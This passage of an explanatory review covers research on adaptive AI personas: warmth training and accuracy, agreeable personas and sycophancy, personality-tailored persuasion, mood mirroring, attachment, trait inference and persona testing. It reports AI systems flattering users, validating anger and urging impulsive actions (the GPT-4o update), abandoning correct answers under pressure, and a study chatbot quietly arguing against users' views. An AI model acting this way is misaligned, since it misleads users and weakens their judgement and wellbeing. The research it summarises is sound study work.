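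### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that missing condition. They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion weights on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The two studies share tests of trivia, common falsehoods and medical knowledge. Average accuracy across these tests and the three models was 66 percent before fine-tuning, 59 percent after fine-tuning on the original replies and 60 percent after fine-tuning on the warm rewrites. In these models, the fine-tuning caused the loss, not the warmth.

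This doesn't refute the *Nature* study, because the cold control there used models with at least 32 billion weights. Almost any such training may make small models worse, as Llama 3.1 8B's fall on MMLU also suggests, while larger models may get worse only when trained to be warm. Nobody has compared warm and ordinary replies in the larger models. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of two of the three shared tests, which leave less room for a comforting but wrong answer. Their sycophancy test couldn't have detected much harm, since the original Llama resisted the user's view less than 4 percent of the time.

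Their second experiment is less favourable to warmth than their title. They trained the same three models on 4,803 examples that were closer to the tests. The replies were either always warm or suited to the task, such as direct for mathematics and firm where a user invited flattery. One test, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. Warm training lowered honesty on MASK in all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27 in Llama, 0.31 to 0.22 in Qwen3 and 0.68 to 0.55 in DeepSeek. The task-suited versions scored 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62. Training the models to always be warm therefore seems to have made them less honest, although MASK has only 125 questions and some of the task-suited versions' advantage may come from the firm replies, which taught them to disagree.

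Prompts that asked for warmth had mixed effects. One lowered GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 0.73 to 0.62. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score from 0.39 to 0.65, perhaps because the prompt's detail encouraged the model to work through the problem, but halved the model's medical reasoning score. GPT-4o mini's trivia score did not drop when the prompt asked for warmth only when the content was emotional.

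### Agreeable characters and sycophancy

*The Personality Illusion* found that an agreeable persona left sycophancy almost unchanged. This seems hard to reconcile with the warmth study, but the results from Fitz and colleagues help explain the difference. The table shows the percentage of disputed answers each model changed when prompted for different levels of agreeableness.

| Model | No personality prompt | High | Medium | Low |
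|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62.5 | 51.1 | 31.6 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 13.2 |

With a prompt for high agreeableness, two models gave in more often than they did with no prompt, one gave in less often and the other two hardly changed. But in all five models, the highly agreeable character gave in more often than the disagreeable one, by 14 to 86 points. The default persona is already agreeable, so asking for more agreeableness changes little, and *The Personality Illusion* compared high agreeableness only with the default.

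Giving a model any described character may also reduce sycophancy. In the data from Fitz and colleagues, asking for a medium level of any of the five traits made every model change its answer less often. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 275 characters on 13 models with up to 20 billion weights. In nine of the models, the average character agreed with users' opinions less often than the model did with no character. Comparing one agreeable character with the default therefore mixes the effect of having a character with the effect of its agreeableness, and the two can cancel out.

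Shah and colleagues found that the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine models, with correlations of up to 0.87, but less sycophantic in GPT-OSS 20B (−0.48). The high correlations are partly a result of averaging each character's behaviour over 4,950 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest correlation, characters agreed with the user only 5 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A program scored the answers by matching keywords, and the questions were about opinions, where agreeing with a user isn't necessarily a mistake.

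Differences in method and task explain much of the remaining disagreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt for three of the same models, accuracy losses were smaller and less consistent than after training, though Qwen still lost up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief. Unlike the moral dilemmas in *The Personality Illusion*, the warmth study's factual questions had correct answers, and its warm models did worst when giving one meant contradicting an upset user. MMLU questions don't involve upset users, so a developer who checks a friendlier model only on tests of that kind could easily miss the problem.

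## What are the risks of a personality that adapts to the user?

An assistant that adapts has to estimate what its user is like or how they feel, and it behaves differently with different people. Both create risks beyond the loss of accuracy that warmth can cause. So far, there is better evidence that people grow attached to a friendly assistant, or leave a conversation too sure that they were right, than there is for manipulation, which is probably the best-known worry.

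### Persuasion by matching traits

Researchers who gave personality tests to 18 models warn that shaping a chatbot's personality could make it more persuasive, according to St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*. The chatbot might, for example, match a message to the reader's traits. An advertiser could sell the same phone to extraverts as a way to meet people and to introverts as a way to enjoy an evening alone. Language models can now write these versions, which until recently people had to write themselves.

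In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone adverts aimed at opposite personalities. One pair had an advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Other pairs covered openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. People compared the two adverts in each pair and filled in a short Big Five inventory. In the larger of two experiments, with 471 people, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion leaned 0.29 standard deviations further towards the extraverted advert. The corresponding figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness. The effect largely persisted when people knew that an AI had tailored the adverts to personality.

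People who prefer one advert to another won't necessarily buy the phone, and the two adverts can differ in content as well as style. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, noticed such a difference in content in smartwatch adverts by GPT-4. The version for open people called the watch "a creative extension of your individuality", while the version for less open people listed health data, calls and payments. In their first study, which covered two topics and two traits, matching messages to readers' personalities worked only for flu vaccine messages aimed at conscientious people. Matching worked more reliably once every version had to mention the same features. Some styles also suited a topic regardless of the reader's personality, such as extraverted messages about music festivals, which people in general preferred.

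For matching to be dangerous, a matched message also has to beat a good ordinary one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. Some of the models received the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some were also trained on details such as age and party. This personalisation added 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Simply telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive. (The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.)

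That study didn't use Big Five traits, so it is only indirect evidence against trait matching. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), adverts that a language model matched to openness or neuroticism did about as well as human-written ones, winning 51.1 percent of comparisons. In a second experiment, the model's adverts used general appeals, such as authority or popularity, and won 59.1 percent. The second experiment also involved images, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

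### Matching the assistant instead of the message

A chatbot could also take on the user's personality, on the theory that people trust those who resemble them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) tested this with 1,000 people, who discussed a controversial topic with an extraverted or introverted version of GPT-5. Both versions moved opinions by about 0.20 points, with no significant difference between extraverted and introverted users. Contrary to the theory, introverts trusted the introverted version less than extraverts did.

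Shared opinions mattered much more. People found an assistant that agreed with them warmer, more trustworthy and more persuasive, but assistants that disagreed changed more minds. How persuasive people find a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how much it has influenced them. The experiment covered only one trait and conversations of up to five minutes, and the extraversion prompt also changed the other four traits.

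Tone doesn't reliably make a chatbot more persuasive either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had GPT-5.4 argue against expert advice about an imaginary flood barrier. The most persuasive of four versions was neutral in tone and didn't mention the user's background. Adding praise and emojis made it less persuasive, and so did explaining things through the user's job or hobbies, but the version that did both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. In all four groups, most people who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. In the charitable-giving experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed trust and empathy but didn't consistently change donations.

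These were all short encounters, and an assistant that someone uses every day might have more influence. The best test so far is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a working chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for a month to get used to it before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end.

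The hidden campaign mostly failed because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in that group had seen it mentioned. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 percent of the group still never saw the subject mentioned. The result is less reassuring for subjects that users raise themselves, such as their health or a purchase.

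Chatbots can clearly persuade people, but these experiments give little reason to think that personality matching makes them much more persuasive. None tested an assistant that learns someone's traits over months and then uses that knowledge to sell them something, so a larger effect is still possible.

### Mirroring moods and beliefs

A system that copies the user's mood can create a feedback loop. Here is a simple version:

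user's anger = own anger + pick-up × assistant's anger

assistant's anger = copying × user's anger

Suppose a user's anger would be 4 out of 10 on its own, and that they also pick up half of whatever anger the assistant expresses. If the assistant stays calm, the user stays at 4. If it fully copies the user's anger, both settle at 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8. If it copies half, the user settles at 4 / (1 − 0.25) = 5.3. I made these numbers up to illustrate how an assistant that matches the user at every step can still push them well beyond where they started. Despair, or confidence in a false belief, could build up in the same way.

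In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had similar effects. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model try to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt that Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

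OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes they together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the other results. Its release process had no test for sycophancy and did not incorporate its research on mirroring and emotional reliance.

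This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't measure how users were affected. The update also changed the model for everyone rather than giving it an adaptive persona. Still, an adaptive system that learns from users' approval would have the same incentive with each user.

There is controlled evidence on the effects of mirroring people's views, but less on mirroring their moods. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed their actions and others got one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated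 its answers 9 percent higher, so a company that relied on user ratings would have picked the more harmful version.

A distressed person needs to feel understood, and a flat, cheerful answer can make things worse. Psychotherapists use emotional validation to calm negative feelings, but language models can validate too early, too often or without good reason, according to *I Understand How You Feel* (2026). Chatbots modelled on the user may also be more engaging without being more helpful. In a study of 180 people, *Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that such chatbots engaged participants more than a generic counsellor did, but greater engagement doesn't necessarily mean that they got better.

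A model that copies the user's mood can also misread it. In *Embodied Empathy* (2026), a study of 16 people, animated characters that reflected the user's emotions made the conversation more engaging when they got the emotion right, but mistakes risked breaking the illusion. One participant saw the characters react to neutral messages.

Distinguishing a user's feelings from their claims is useful because an assistant can always acknowledge the feelings without endorsing the claims. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) scores how well a reply validates someone's emotions separately from whether it takes their side. "It makes sense that you'd feel frustrated" acknowledges an emotion without agreeing that a colleague is plotting against the user. In terms of the loop above, the assistant can recognise anger without expressing any.

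### Attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found an activation direction in Llama 3.1 70B for seeking a relationship with the user, including through humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They added or subtracted this direction at different strengths to make five versions of the assistant. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

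The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

| Measure of attachment | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the assistant | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the assistant | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |

Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, not the most extreme one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at parting still grew over the month. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social health, and people didn't rate the relationship-seeking versions as any more helpful. The effects are modest, but Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in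 2025 already leaned towards relationship-seeking behaviour.

Adapting to the individual seems to matter less than this general style. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an assistant for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's assistant had access to earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long survey about the user, and a third's had neither. Closeness to the assistant grew at about the same rate in all three groups. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. However, five days is short, and the assistants tailored their advice rather than their personality.

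An assistant that affirms the user's views can also make people slightly less satisfied with their real social contact. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), whose team includes all three researchers behind the *Nature* study of warm models, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They kept the instructions on tone the same and varied only whether the assistant affirmed the user's views. People with the affirming version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people.

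That difference is small, and it concerns how people felt rather than what they did. A separate experiment, in which 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging assistant, is more worrying. Of these people, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the affirming one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. If an adaptive system treats such choices as evidence of what suits a user, it will tend to become more affirming.

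### Inferring traits and moods

A chatbot that adapts to a user's neuroticism has to estimate it from what they write, because few people say how neurotic they are. The estimate is new personal information that the user never gave and may not know exists, and an employer or insurer could be interested in it.

These estimates are better than chance but poor for individuals. In earlier research on people, trait scores that a program estimated from text correlated at 0.38 with questionnaire scores. If both kinds of score follow normal distributions, a program this good would put someone on the correct side of the average

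1/2 + arcsin(0.38) / π = 62 percent

of the time, when guessing would get 50 percent. Newer methods may do better. Pielage and colleagues cite studies in which language models partly matched purpose-built classifiers, perhaps with a tendency to flatter. But most of that research used long texts or what people had written about themselves, and reading a momentary state from a few lines of chat is harder.

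Users aren't much safer when estimates of their personality are inaccurate. A company with millions of users can profit from estimates that are only slightly better than chance, while individual users bear the consequences of the mistakes. Mistakes can also make tailoring counterproductive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that in two studies of donation appeals, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

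*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) shows that models can infer political leanings, as well as personality, from what people write. The table of attachment results suggests that a friendlier style can lead people to reveal more. Memory may have the same effect. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, disclosures increased faster over the five days when the assistant remembered earlier conversations, although participants didn't report sharing more.

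Much of this risk is avoidable, because adaptation doesn't always need a profile of the user. The program behind the virtual patient estimates only how dominant and warm the user is being, and it could delete those estimates when the chat ends. An assistant can respond to an anxious message without recording that its author is an anxious person. A developer can learn about lasting preferences by asking the user. Asking "Do you want short answers?" is less intrusive and probably more accurate than estimating conscientiousness.

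### Testing thousands of personas

A safety test normally covers one model with one system prompt. A persona with five traits at five levels each has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states, and the results for one state may not apply to the others. For example, GPT-4.1 abandoned far more of its answers when they were disputed if it had a careless persona.

Testing single questions in all 3,125 states is feasible. A hundred questions in each state would produce 312,500 answers, which software can collect and score. Conversations are harder to test because there are nearly 9.8 million ways to move from one state to a different one, and a problem might appear only after a particular sequence of moves.

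A developer can sample instead. If 300 randomly chosen states all pass, then with 95 percent confidence no more than about 1 percent of all states would fail. That still leaves room for about 30 bad ones, and users in distress may push the system towards exactly those. A more systematic method is to choose states so that they cover every combination of a few traits:

| What the test covers | States needed |
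|---|---|
| every pair of levels on any two traits | 25 |
| every mixture of extreme highs and lows | 32 |
| every combination of levels on any three traits | 125 |
| every state | 3,125 |

The 25-state test would catch a failure that needs only high agreeableness and high neuroticism, but it could miss one that also needs low conscientiousness. The 125-state test would catch that failure. Combinations matter in practice: OpenAI found that changes that had each looked beneficial caused problems when combined.

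A persona with fewer states is easier to test. The virtual patient has only 25, so its developers could test them all. A customer service assistant could work with three levels of warmth and two of formality, and a careless or hostile state would serve no obvious purpose. Limiting how far the persona can move after one message would also rule out most transitions between states.

When something still goes wrong, it helps to have a log of the analyser's scores, the state before and after each message, and the exact prompt. The software by Pielage and colleagues has a development mode that shows the current state and the chance of moving to each of the others, so a person can see why the patient suddenly became hostile. A developer who works only with activations or trained weights has no such readable record. But a log like this also records the user's moods, so the developer needs to limit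 who can see it and how long it is kept.

Finally, some rules should hold in every state, such as giving the same facts to everyone or directing a suicidal user to help. The program should keep these rules outside the text it rewrites. Even then, a persona can make a model less likely to follow its other instructions, so the rules need testing in every state. A separate program that checks each reply without seeing the persona would be a sensible second safeguard.

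### The case for adapting

A personality that never changes has drawbacks as well. Clinicians can't practise calming an angry patient with a chatbot that is always pleasant. Someone who reads with difficulty may need shorter sentences and more patience than a lawyer, and few people want the same manner from a brainstorming partner as from a tool that checks invoices. OpenAI points out in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

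Adaptation can also make an assistant safer, as when a model becomes firmer with a user who seems to want flattery, or calmer as a user gets angrier. Much of the danger comes from adapting by giving people more of whatever they respond well to.

So far, there is little evidence from real users of these benefits. Adjusting the length, vocabulary and format of answers may provide most of the benefit for accessibility and fit to the task without changing the assistant's personality.

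### Tone, values and the law

Developers mostly try to let a model's tone vary while keeping its values fixed. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, compares Claude to an actor. Claude can adopt a different voice or persona when a company asks for one, but its underlying values should stay the same, and the company can't use a persona to make it abandon its principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, rules out flattery and says the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. ChatGPT users can also choose between several preset personalities, which OpenAI intends as a choice of style.

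The experiments on affirmation partly support this line. When Ibrahim, Hafner and their team held tone constant, affirming people's views was enough to cause harm. But tone can't be fully separated from accuracy, since training models to sound warmer also made them less accurate. The line also doesn't address attachment. Most people would call humour, apparent emotion and personal stories tone, yet in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues these were enough on their own to make people sad to leave the assistants.

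The law covers only some of these risks. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. An assistant that took advantage of a lonely user to sell subscriptions might break these rules, but loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and a regulator would have to demonstrate significant harm. The rules would be very hard to apply to an assistant that only becomes a little more agreeable each week.

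Serapio-García, whose team has called for regulation, argues that rules are pointless if nobody knows what they are measuring, St John's College, Cambridge, reports. A questionnaire score would be a poor basis for regulating an adaptive persona because it barely predicts behaviour. A regulator could instead ask a company to show how its assistant responds to the same false belief, or the same request for money advice, when the user is calm, furious or in despair.
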